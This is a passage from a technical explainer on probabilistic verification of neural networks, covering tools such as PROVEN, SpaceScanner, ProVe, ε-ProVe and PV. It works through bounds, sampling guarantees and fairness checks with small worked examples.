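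VeriFair cannot guarantee its answer with certainty, and it produces no list of boxes for others to check. It also needs enough samples from each group, which Bastani and colleagues obtain by drawing applicants from the whole population and discarding those outside the group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, each usable sample takes about 100 draws. Fairness definitions with narrower groups require even more draws. Equal opportunity, for example, compares approval rates only among qualified applicants.

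### From linear bounds to probabilities

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds a probability using the output of CROWN, without samples or boxes. The input is an image with random noise added to each pixel. Let g be the score of the class that the network originally predicted minus the score of another class. As long as g is positive, the network still scores the original class higher than the other class despite the noise.

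CROWN provides linear functions L and U with L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in a box around the image. If L is positive at some noisy image X in this box, then so is g, and if g is positive, then so is U. It follows that

P[L(X) > 0] ≤ P[g(X) > 0] ≤ P[U(X) > 0].

The outer probabilities are much easier to compute than the one in the middle, because L and U are linear. Suppose that the pixels Xᵢ are independent and Gaussian (normally distributed), with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, and let

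L(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + d.

Each term aᵢXᵢ is Gaussian with mean aᵢμᵢ and variance aᵢ²σᵢ². A sum of independent Gaussian variables is again Gaussian, and both the means and the variances add up. L(X) is therefore Gaussian with

mean m = a₁μ₁ + … + aₙμₙ + d and variance s² = a₁²σ₁² + … + aₙ²σₙ².

This gives P[L(X) > 0] = Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z. For example, if m is three times s, the lower bound is 99.87%. The calculation for U is the same. For Gaussian inputs, this formula exactly measures the region on one side of a slanted boundary in one step, whereas FairSquare would need infinitely many boxes.

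However, the argument has a gap, because Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, while CROWN's bounds hold only inside the box. Weng and colleagues require each σᵢ to be at most a third of the distance from the centre of the box to its sides, and they treat the result as an approximation. At that limit, a single pixel stays inside the box with probability 99.7%. But images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and if the noise in each pixel is independent, the probability that all of them stay inside is only 12%. Subtracting the probability of leaving the box makes the lower bound sound. For these images, that probability is below 0.05% if σᵢ is a fifth of the distance.

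Noise with a fixed maximum size ε avoids the problem. For independent noise that is symmetric around zero, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that

P[L(X) > 0] ≥ 1 − exp( −m² / (2ε²(a₁² + … + aₙ²)) )

whenever m is positive. They call this lower bound a "confidence", but it involves no sampling. It is a certain statement about how often random noise leaves the decision unchanged.

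A worst-case proof requires m > ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), since an attacker could push every pixel in the most harmful direction. If all 784 weights have the same size a, this means m > 784·ε·a. A probability of at least 99.99% only requires m ≥ 120·ε·a, because most of the random noise cancels. With the same linear bounds, the permitted noise could therefore be about 6.5 times as large.

The measured gains were much smaller. The table shows the largest noise that Weng and colleagues could certify, averaged over ten images. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

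| Network | Worst case | At least 99.99% | At least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 |

The gain is 79% for the smallest network but only 16% for the largest, which has about 10,000 neurons. More noise enlarges the box, which loosens CROWN's bounds. For the largest network, lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% hardly increases the certified noise, because the limit comes almost entirely from the loose bounds.

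For the two-input network, CROWN's lower bound on f over the whole square is −x₁, which is at least 0 only when x₁ = 0. Under the uniform distribution this has probability 0, so the method proves nothing about how often the output is safe. It also proves nothing when x₁ is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/6. The formula then gives Φ(−3), or about 0.13%, but this comes entirely from negative values of x₁, which are outside the square.

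The upper bound again depends on the slopes of CROWN's lower lines. Slopes of 0, which were better for the worst case, give f ≤ 0.5, so the bound on the probability is 1. Slopes of 1 give f ≤ 1.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0 with probability 0.75 under a uniform distribution, so they give a tighter bound on the probability.

PROVEN computes its bounds for a single box, without splitting it. Splitting the square at x₁ = 0.5 and running CROWN on each half would help. On the left half, the new lower bound is f ≥ 1/6 − 2x₁/3, which is at least 0 when x₁ ≤ 0.25, so the output is provably safe with probability at least 0.25.

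Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, assume less about the inputs. Their method needs only the inputs' means and covariances to compute an upper bound on the probability of violating a safety property. It replaces each activation function with linear and quadratic constraints that the function always satisfies. This gives a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve. The bound holds for every distribution with those means and covariances, so it tends to be weaker. For example, a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by at least three standard deviations with a probability of 0.13%, but if only the mean and variance are known, the best possible upper bound is 10%.

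### One polytope per activation pattern

In *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020) warn that statistical methods such as sampling may underestimate the effect of rare inputs that cause bad behaviour. Their tool, SpaceScanner, computes sound bounds like FairSquare, but it uses polytopes, which are regions with flat faces at any angle, instead of boxes.

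It finds the polytopes by concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") execution, a software testing technique. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the technique as alternating between running a program on particular inputs and analysing the path each run takes. A ReLU network has such paths because each neuron can be written as an "if" statement. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already translated networks into ordinary programs this way to analyse them.

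SpaceScanner runs the network on an input to find which neurons are on and which are off, called the input's activation pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope defined by linear conditions, and the network is a single linear function on it. SpaceScanner collects these conditions, computes bounds on the polytope's probability and continues with another input. It rejects inputs whose pattern it has already processed.

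The two-input network has four patterns, and each covers a triangle with a quarter of the square's area:

| Sample input | Neurons on | Output on the triangle | Safe area | Unsafe area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | none | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | first | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | second | 0.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | both | 1.5 − 2x₁ | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

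After the first two inputs, the analysis has found a safe area of 0.4375 and an unsafe area of 0.0625, so the probability of a safe output must be between 0.4375 and 0.9375. The bounds are valid at every step, so a user can stop at any time. After all four inputs, the safe areas add up to 0.6875, the exact probability, which FairSquare's boxes could only approach.

Polytopes fit the network's behaviour exactly, but they are much harder to measure than boxes. Albarghouthi and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that even computing the plain volume of a polytope is #P-hard. The number of patterns can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Converse and colleagues limit the measurement problem by computing an interval for each probability, which they can make as narrow as necessary. If there are too many patterns, they can stop before finding them all, but the bounds are then wider.

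Converse and colleagues tested SpaceScanner on fairness, robustness and sensitivity, using ACAS Xu for the robustness study. Boetius and colleagues report that SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on average in the robustness study, compared with 21 seconds for PV, their own 2024 verifier. PV again uses boxes, but it bounds the output on each box with bound propagation instead of an SMT solver.

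## Counting unsafe inputs, 2023 and 2024

FairSquare and SpaceScanner were built for inputs with a known probability distribution. Marzari and colleagues at the University of Verona studied a narrower problem, in which every input in a region is equally likely. In 2023 they named it #DNN-verification, after "deep neural network". The task is to count the inputs in the region that violate a safety property. Dividing this count by the total number of inputs in the region gives the violation rate.

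A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs, so #DNN-verification counts unsafe points on a grid, which can be as fine as the computer's number format allows. For the two-input network from the earlier sections, a grid with spacing 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The output is unsafe at 3,175 of them, a violation rate of 31.1%. The unsafe region covers 31.25% of the input area, and the violation rate gets closer to this value on finer grids. #DNN-verification is therefore probabilistic verification of a single probability under a uniform distribution.

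### Why exact counting is hard

NP is the class of yes/no questions, such as "Does this formula have a solution?", for which a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. #P is the class of matching counting questions, such as "How many solutions does this formula have?" A problem is #P-complete if it is in #P and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

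#DNN-verification belongs to #P because checking an input takes only one run of the network. To show that it is complete, Marzari and colleagues reuse the translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks by Katz and colleagues. Take a formula with two clauses, "a or b or c" and "not a or b or c". The network computes

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

y₂ = 1 − ReLU(a − b − c)

and an input counts as a violation if y₁ + y₂ = 2. Of the eight combinations of 0 and 1, only (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) fail to reach this total, so there are six violations. The formula also has six solutions. The two numbers always agree, because each solution corresponds to exactly one violation. An algorithm that counts violations can therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula, a problem that Leslie Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979. For simplicity, the proof allows only 0 and 1 as inputs.

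Boetius and colleagues point out that general probabilistic verification is at least as hard as #DNN-verification, which is a special case of it. But the hardest instances do not necessarily resemble practical ones. The hardness proof constructs networks with one input for every variable in the formula, whereas the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs.

Hardness also depends on which kind of error is acceptable. Computing the count to within a factor of two is still hard, because any such estimate would separate zero violations from one and so solve 3-SAT. Estimating the violation rate to within one percentage point is easy, because by Hoeffding's inequality about 38,000 random samples are enough for 99.9% confidence, however large the network is. For example, if a formula with 300 variables has a single solution, the violation rate of its network is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Sampling would almost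 certainly miss the violation, but the resulting estimate of 0% would still be well within one percentage point of the true rate.

### Exact counting by splitting

The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues uses a worst-case verifier to check whether a box contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the algorithm does not split it further. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. The violation rate is the total size of the entirely unsafe boxes divided by the size of the region.

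For the two-input network, a complete verifier settles the left half of the square immediately, whereas interval arithmetic had to split it first. But checking each box is an NP-complete problem, and the algorithm may have to check a very large number of boxes. Networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons took between three and four hours. For networks with five or ten inputs, the algorithm produced no answer within 24 hours.

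Davide Corsi, Enrico Marchesini and Alessandro Farinelli introduced ProVe in 2021. It uses interval bounds instead of calls to a complete verifier, and a GPU lets it bound many boxes at once. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) describes its successor, ProVe_SLR, which processes each level of the search tree in parallel and gets tighter bounds from symbolic linear relaxation (SLR). Like CROWN, SLR encloses an unstable neuron between two lines. It sets the slope α of the lower line to u/(u − ℓ) so that the lines are parallel. The tighter bounds settle larger boxes but need more memory, because each bound on a neuron is a formula with a coefficient for every input of the network.

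ProVe_SLR took almost nine hours to find the violation rate of 1.43% for an ACAS Xu network. It took about 12 hours for a network with a rate of 0.15% and about 5 hours for one with a rate of 2.2%. A basic counter without parallel processing or linear relaxation failed to finish any of the three within 24 hours. The "exact" rates still depend on the finest resolution used, because boxes cannot completely fill a region with slanted edges.

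Marzari and colleagues also proposed a randomised method, CountingProVe, which reduces the problem to one small box:

1. Sample some unsafe inputs and split the box so that about half of them are on each side.
2. Keep one side at random, and repeat until the box is small enough for exact counting.
3. After s splits, multiply the number of violations in the final box by 2ˢ, then divide by a safety factor 2^β.

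On average, a single run returns the true count divided by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, its result exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe runs t times and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if every run is too high. This happens with probability at most 2^(−βt), or 0.8% for the paper's values of β = 0.02 and t = 350. Applying the method to safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. For the ACAS Xu networks, the lower and upper bounds were 2.8 percentage points apart on average after about four hours.

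### ε-ProVe and tolerance limits

Developers who want to retrain a network or block its unsafe outputs need to know where the unsafe inputs are, which a violation rate does not show. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues therefore developed ε-ProVe, a tool that lists safe regions, and described it in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024.

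ε-ProVe searches through boxes like ProVe but replaces the guaranteed bounds with samples. It runs the network on n random inputs from a box and records the lowest and highest outputs. If the lowest is at least 0, it labels the box safe. If the highest is below 0, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the box, down to a minimum size set by ε, and leaves out any boxes that are still mixed at that size.

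The label "safe" could be wrong because the samples may have missed some unsafe inputs. Suppose that more than a share 1 − R of the box is unsafe. A random input is then safe with a probability below R, and n independent inputs are all safe with a probability below Rⁿ. The confidence for a single box is therefore

α = 1 − Rⁿ.

This is an application of tolerance limits, which the statistician Samuel Wilks studied in 1942. The formula requires no knowledge of the network.

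The experiments used R = 99.5% and n = 3,500, so the chance of wrongly accepting a particular box is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Because the tool may return thousands of boxes, Marzari and colleagues require (1 − Rⁿ)^m to be at least 99.9%, where m is the number of boxes. This guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the volume of each returned "safe" box is unsafe, so a box may still contain some unsafe inputs. When they checked 252 of these boxes with ProVe, 250 contained no violations, and the other two had violation rates of 0.03% and 0.05%.

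For the ACAS Xu network with the 1.43% violation rate, ε-ProVe labelled 97.38% of the region safe in 19 seconds. Up to 0.5% of that volume may be unsafe, so the guaranteed safe share is 96.9% and the violation rate is at most 3.1%.

ε-ProVe can wrongly accept any box it tests, so m should count all the tested boxes, not only those it returns. The experiments allowed up to 18 successive splits, which can produce 524,287 boxes. Maintaining 99.9% confidence would then take about 4,010 samples per box, only slightly more than the 3,500 used.

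A second guarantee concerns how much of the safe region the tool finds, but it applies only if the smallest permitted box covers more than a fraction 1 − R of the whole region. It does not apply to the experiments, because after 18 halvings a box covers less than 0.0004% of the region, far below the required 0.5%. The measured results were still good. On average, the safe share that ε-ProVe reported was 1.27% below the reference value.

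### Sampling or certainty

If only the violation rate matters, plain sampling is much faster than any of these tools. Marzari and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu network with the 1.43% violation rate on one million random inputs in half a second and found a rate of 1.44%. By Hoeffding's inequality, this estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate with 99.9% confidence.

Rare failures are a harder test for sampling. If a network's failure rate is p, the probability that n independent samples contain no failures is

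(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

This is at most δ whenever p is at least ln(1/δ)/n. If a tester sees no failures, they can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

p < ln(1/δ)/n.

For a limit of one in a million and 99.9% confidence, n must be ln(1,000) × 1,000,000, or about 6.9 million. The size of the network affects only the time for each run. At the speed of the ACAS Xu test, 6.9 million runs would take less than four seconds.

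A network that meets the limit can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has only about a 3% chance of getting through 6.9 million samples without a failure. A test that allows a few failures needs more samples to reach the same confidence.

Marzari and colleagues argue that sampling is not enough when expensive hardware and human lives are at risk. They tested a small network with three inputs on one million samples and found no violations, but ProVe_SLR then found a violation rate of 0.00012%. This is consistent with the formula, because one million samples without a violation only support a rate below 0.00069% at 99.9% confidence. A network with a 0.00012% violation rate has about a 30% chance of showing no violations in a million samples. With 6.9 million samples, that chance would fall to 0.03%.

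Boetius and colleagues want certainty for critical uses, including education, medicine, driving and flight. Small chances of error add up across many such uses. If a developer tests 100 networks that are all slightly above the limit, and each has a 0.1% chance of passing, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one passes. A sound verifier would reject each of them or leave it undecided. However, tripling the number of samples would reduce each network's chance of passing to about 10⁻⁹.

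Extremely low limits are a more serious problem because the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p. At two million runs per second, testing for a failure rate of one in a billion takes about an hour, but testing for one in a trillion takes 40 days. Sampling can never prove that the rate is exactly zero, but a worst-case verifier sometimes can, as VeriNet did for an ACAS Xu network that ε-ProVe had labelled completely safe. The computation needed for a sound proof depends on the network and its inputs, so it may be much less than sampling needs for one network and impractical for another.

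### Sampling-based verifiers since 2025

Tools from 2025 and 2026 use samples for other parts of the problem. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) combines samples with linear bounds like CROWN's. These bounds depend on the range of each neuron's input, and guaranteed ranges are often too wide. The method uses samples and tolerance limits to estimate narrower ranges, which give tighter bounds on the output. These tighter bounds hold with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

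ε-ProVe can return so many small boxes that the results are hard to interpret or even exhaust the computer's memory. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RF-ProVe, which trains a collection of decision trees on sampled inputs to find larger boxes. RF-ProVe then draws n = ln δ / ln R new samples from a candidate box and keeps the box only if all of them have the desired output. For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, this takes 1,379 samples. However, RF-ProVe skips the new samples if the box already contains enough training samples. The formula doesn't strictly apply then, because the tree chose the box after seeing those samples.

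A recurrent network's output also depends on a hidden state that summarises earlier inputs. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) present RNN-ProVe, a tool for verifying controllers of this kind, in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed current observation, the tool estimates how many of the possible hidden states lead to an unwanted action. Sampling hidden states uniformly would include many that could never occur, so the tool trains a classifier to recognise realistic ones. The relevance of the estimate therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy.

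Samples can also help a verifier that gives guaranteed results. Li and colleagues use them to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and decide where to split the region, then compute their guaranteed range.

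## The input-splitting verifier of 2024 and 2025

PV (short for ProbabilisticVerification) adds up the probabilities of boxes under a wide range of distributions, as the earlier tool FairSquare did, but uses bound propagation instead of slow solver calls, as ProVe_SLR did. Boetius and colleagues at the University of Konstanz first posted it in May 2024 and presented it at ICML in July 2025.

PV's inner procedure, ProbabilityBounds, narrows the bounds on a single probability. Its outer loop substitutes the bounds on all the probabilities into the specification and checks whether they are tight enough to show that the specification holds or fails.

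### Bounding one probability

Let p be the probability that g(x, net(x)) ≥ 0. ProbabilityBounds starts with one branch, the whole input space, and with the bounds ℓ = 0 and u = 1, which hold for any probability. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select the N branches with the highest probability.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on g for each of them, usually with CROWN.
3. If the lower bound on g is at least 0, the event happens everywhere in the branch, so add the branch's probability to ℓ. If the upper bound on g is below 0, the event never happens there, so subtract the branch's probability from u. Remove these branches from the list.
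4. Report ℓ and u to the outer loop.
5. Cut each of the other selected branches in two and put both parts on the list.

The bounds are valid after every round, so a user can stop at any time. The latest bounds are always the best so far because ℓ never falls and u never rises. The gap u − ℓ is the total probability of the branches still on the list.

Boetius and colleagues call the selection rule in step 1 SelectProb and took the idea from FairSquare. Settling a branch narrows the gap by exactly that branch's probability, so the most probable branches can narrow it the most. In worst-case verification, branch order matters little when the property is true, because the verifier has to settle every branch. A probabilistic verifier usually stops with many branches unsettled, so its bounds depend on which ones it tried first.

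ProbabilityBounds only splits inputs, so every branch is a box and its probability is easy to compute. Splitting neurons would produce regions with slanted sides, whose probabilities take a lot of computation. Boetius and colleagues suggest neuron splitting as a promising direction for future work, and Wang and Tsiotras pursued it in 2025.

### The two-input network, box by box

The two-input network from the earlier sections shows how the bounds develop. With inputs uniformly distributed over the unit square, the probability of a box is its area, and the exact probability of a safe output is 11/16, or 0.6875. Interval arithmetic is enough for a calculation by hand. On a box with x₁ from a to b and x₂ from c to d, it gives

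0.5 − ReLU(b + d − 1) − ReLU(b − c) ≤ f ≤ 0.5 − ReLU(a + c − 1) − ReLU(a − d).

When the square is cut into four quadrants, these bounds prove the left half safe and leave the right half undecided, as in the worst-case search. The probability of a safe output is therefore in [0.5, 1].

Cutting every quadrant into four gives sixteen boxes. The eight on the left are already safe. The network treats x₂ and 1 − x₂ alike, so the eight on the right come in pairs with the same bounds:

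| x₁ | x₂ | Interval bounds on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25, and 0.75 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25, and 0.75 to 1 | −0.75 to 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 0.25 |

The two boxes in the third row have an upper bound of exactly 0. Each contains only one safe input, the corner at (0.75, 0.25) or (0.75, 0.75), where f = 0. A single point has probability zero under a uniform distribution, so counting both boxes as unsafe would be correct here and would narrow the range to [0.5, 0.875].

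However, ProbabilityBounds only counts a box as unsafe if the upper bound is strictly below 0, so it has to split these two boxes again, and the range stays at [0.5, 1]. The strict rule is necessary because a function can equal its upper bound of 0 across a whole interval. For example, g(x) = −ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 for every x between 0 and 0.5 and negative above that. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that g ≥ 0 is 0.5. But the upper bound of g on [0, 1] is 0, so a verifier without the strict rule would count the entire interval as a violation and report a probability of 0.

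The rule costs little in the example. After another cut in each direction, three of the four parts of each corner box have upper bounds below 0, and only the part that touches the corner remains open. The table shows the bounds if ProbabilityBounds keeps cutting every open box in both directions:

| Side of the smallest boxes | ℓ | u | Open boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
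| 1/8 | 0.594 | 0.844 | 16 |
| 1/16 | 0.641 | 0.766 | 32 |
| 1/32 | 0.664 | 0.727 | 64 |

Once the boxes have sides of 1/4, each round halves the gap and doubles the number of open boxes. FairSquare follows the same pattern because both tools approximate slanted boundaries with boxes. Narrowing the gap to less than 0.001 takes about 16,400 boxes in this scheme, compared with 511 for FairSquare, which searches for the largest boxes that fit. But each box requires only a few additions and multiplications, whereas each FairSquare solver call took about a second for a network of similar size.

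The number of open boxes grows faster with more inputs. If all n inputs matter, the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs has n − 1 dimensions, so halving the sides of the boxes along it multiplies their number by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the factor is about 16.

CROWN gives tighter bounds on some of these boxes. At the sixteen-box stage, it lowers the upper bound on all four boxes in the right-hand column to exactly 0, so the strict rule keeps them open. One more cut at x₁ = 0.875 shows that the right half of each is unsafe.

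### How PV cuts a box

A cut always affects a single input, and the rule depends on the type of input.

If a continuous input has a lower and an upper limit, PV cuts its range at the midpoint, even if another point would better separate safe from unsafe inputs. Li and colleagues instead place their cuts with regression trees trained on samples near the boundary.

If an input has no lower or upper limit, as with a normal distribution, PV cuts it at 0. If it has a lower limit a but no upper limit, PV cuts it at 2a or 1, whichever is larger. Starting from a lower limit of 0, repeated cuts therefore fall at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the 21st is above one million. PV mirrors this rule for inputs with only an upper limit.

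Each of these cuts produces one part with limits on both sides, which PV can later halve, and one part that still extends to infinity. Bounds on the infinite part are often infinite too, so PV may never settle it. But its probability soon becomes negligible. For a standard normal distribution, 16% of the probability lies above 1, 2.3% above 2 and 0.003% above 4. SelectProb then stops selecting this part because other branches are more probable.

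For integer inputs such as age, PV cuts the range at its midpoint and rounds to the whole numbers on either side. The range from 0 to 9 becomes 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. After finitely many cuts, each branch contains a single value.

Categories need a different rule because networks usually receive them in one-hot form, with one input for each category. The input for the person's category is 1 and the others are 0. Suppose a network distinguishes private, public and self-employed workers. PV can cut on "private", which creates one branch with the inputs fixed at (1, 0, 0). The other branch fixes the first input at 0 and leaves the other two open. PV can cut this branch on "public" and then on "self-employed". The last cut leaves a branch with the inputs (0, 0, 0), which PV discards because it describes nobody.

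Until then, the bounds on the network's output must also hold for inputs that cannot describe a real person. For example, the branch for everyone outside the private sector is a box in which the second and third inputs both range from 0 to 1, so it includes (0, 1, 1), a worker who is both publicly employed and self-employed.

### Choosing which input to cut

The simplest heuristic, LongestEdge, cuts the input with the widest range. It does not take the network into account, so it can waste many cuts on an input that hardly affects the output. Its choices also depend on units, since the range of an age input is twelve times as wide in months as in years.

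BaBSB, short for "branch and bound with smart branching", estimates how useful each cut would be. Boetius and colleagues adapted it from a heuristic that Bunel and colleagues developed for worst-case verification. For every input, PV tries the cut and computes bounds on g for both halves with interval arithmetic, which is faster than CROWN. The score of a cut is

max(largest lower bound, −smallest upper bound),

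taken over the two halves, and PV makes the cut with the highest score. A score of at least 0 usually means that the cut will settle one of the halves. (The exception is an upper bound of exactly 0.)

For example, consider the box with x₁ from 0.5 to 0.75 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.5 in the two-input network. LongestEdge has no preference because both ranges have the same width. BaBSB compares these halves:

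| Cut | Bounds on the lower half | Bounds on the upper half | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ at 0.625 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 0.375 | 0 |
| x₂ at 0.375 | −0.125 to 0.375 | −0.125 to 0.5 | −0.125 |

It therefore cuts x₁, and the half with x₁ below 0.625 is safe straight away.

The original heuristic scores a cut by the worse of its two halves, which suits worst-case verification because a proof has to cover both. In probabilistic verification, settling even one half narrows the bounds, so PV's version uses the better half. It also considers upper bounds, because proving a region unsafe is as useful as proving it safe. Boetius and colleagues report that this version worked best of those they tried. PV solved all 18 problems in a fairness benchmark within the time limit with BaBSB, but only eight with LongestEdge.

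### Which input distributions PV supports

PV has to compute the probability of every box. For independent inputs, this probability is a product with one factor per input, as in FairSquare. The inputs can have any discrete or continuous distribution for which PV can compute these factors. PV also accepts mixtures of such distributions. The probability of a box under a mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the components.

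Real attributes are rarely independent. A Bayesian network can represent the connections between them. Despite its name, it is not a neural network but a way of writing down a probability distribution. It consists of variables connected by arrows, without cycles, and each variable has a distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of a combination of values is then

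P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Suppose 40% of applicants belong to a disadvantaged group, and 50% of this group but 30% of other applicants have at most five years of experience. The Bayesian network has one arrow, from group to experience. The box of disadvantaged applicants with at most five years of experience has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The box of all applicants with at most five years of experience has probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. The sum for any box has finitely many terms as long as each variable depends on its parents through a finite number of cases.

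For one of their benchmarks, Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to US census data. In this network, the distribution of education, for example, depends on sex and race. Where a variable depends on age, only the age group (17–34, 35–59 or 60–95) matters, which avoids a separate distribution for every year of age.

PV can handle more distributions by adding a layer in front of the network. For example, one of FairSquare's population models caps years of education at the person's age. Boetius and colleagues reproduce this with a layer that computes min(education, age) and passes the other inputs through unchanged. PV then works with the simpler distribution of the values before the cap.

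Correlated Gaussian variables need the same kind of layer. No simple formula gives the probability of a box under a correlated Gaussian distribution. However, such variables are linear combinations of independent ones. If the mean is μ and the covariance matrix is Σ = AAᵀ, then

z = Ax + μ

has the required distribution when the entries of x are independent standard normal variables. For two variables with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.6, one possible choice is z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. PV adds this linear layer to the network and cuts the range of x, where the probability of a box is again a simple product.

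The disadvantage is that boundaries parallel to an axis can become slanted. The condition z₂ ≥ 1 has such a boundary in z, but in x it becomes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ ≥ 1. PV could settle the original condition with one well-placed cut, whereas the new one requires more and more small boxes along the slanted boundary.

Inputs may also come from a polytope, a region defined by linear conditions Ax ≤ b. PV encloses the polytope in a box and uses the definition of conditional probability:

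P[g ≥ 0 | Ax ≤ b] = P[g ≥ 0 and Ax ≤ b] / P[Ax ≤ b].

The min function can express the "and" in the numerator, so both probabilities fit the general form. For the two-input network, the condition x₂ ≤ x₁ selects the lower right half of the square. Safe inputs in that half have an area of 0.25, so the conditional probability of a safe output is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. PV has to bound both areas with boxes, even though the area of the half is obvious from the geometry. It should first confirm that the denominator is above 0, since the ratio is otherwise undefined. ProbabilityBounds can do this by finding one box with positive probability inside the polytope.

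### From probabilities to a verdict

PV runs one copy of ProbabilityBounds for each probability in the specification, in parallel on several processor cores or GPUs. After each round, the outer loop collects the latest bounds on p₁, …, pᵥ and uses interval arithmetic to compute bounds on f(p₁, …, pᵥ). If the lower bound is at least 0, PV reports that the specification holds. If the upper bound is below 0, it reports a violation. Otherwise, it waits for tighter bounds.

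Demographic parity with γ = 0.8 has the specification

f = (p₁·p₄)/(p₂·p₃) − 0.8 ≥ 0,

where p₁ and p₃ are the probabilities of a "yes" for a disadvantaged and an advantaged applicant, and p₂ and p₄ are the sizes of the two groups. At the start, all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The denominator could then be 0, so the ratio has no upper limit and its lower limit is 0.

The group sizes do not depend on the neural network's decisions, so PV can compute both exactly once a single cut on the protected attribute has separated the groups. In this example, they are p₂ = 0.4 and p₄ = 0.6. The same cut lowers the upper bound on p₁ from 1 to 0.4, because advantaged applicants can't count towards p₁ and PV subtracts their whole group.

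The remaining work is to bound p₁ and p₃. Suppose that after some time PV has found that p₁ is in [0.15, 0.22] and p₃ is in [0.28, 0.36]. Interval arithmetic proceeds as follows:

- The numerator p₁·p₄ lies between 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 and 0.22 × 0.6 = 0.132.
- The denominator p₂·p₃ lies between 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112 and 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144.
- The ratio lies between 0.09/0.144 ≈ 0.63 and 0.132/0.112 ≈ 1.18.

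This is inconclusive, because the range contains 0.8. PV continues until p₁ is in [0.18, 0.20] and p₃ is in [0.30, 0.33]. The numerator is now between 0.108 and 0.12, and the denominator between 0.12 and 0.132. The ratio is therefore at least 0.108/0.132 ≈ 0.818, which proves parity. The exact ratio could still be anywhere between 0.818 and 1.

The bounds must be tighter when the true ratio is closer to the threshold. If the true ratio is 0.9, a proof is still possible when the errors in p₁ and p₃ together lower the computed ratio by up to 11%. If it is 0.81, the limit is only 1.2%, so the verifier needs many more boxes.

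The copies of ProbabilityBounds don't share their results, even though two of them, one for p₁ and one for p₃, bound the same network on many of the same boxes. The outer loop also doesn't direct more computation towards whichever probability causes most of the uncertainty.

### Why the bounds are sound

In a plain-language summary for ICML, Boetius and colleagues emphasise that PV always gives the correct answer but may take some time to find it. The proof that its answers are correct is short. Let S be the union of all boxes that ProbabilityBounds has counted towards the event g ≥ 0, and let V be the union of those that it has counted against the event. CROWN's bounds on g are valid, so every input in S satisfies g ≥ 0 and every input in V satisfies g < 0. This gives

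P(S) ≤ P(g ≥ 0) = p and P(V) ≤ P(g < 0) = 1 − p.

The boxes do not overlap, except along shared sides that have probability zero. Adding up their probabilities therefore gives exactly P(S) and P(V). Since ℓ = P(S) and u = 1 − P(V), it follows that

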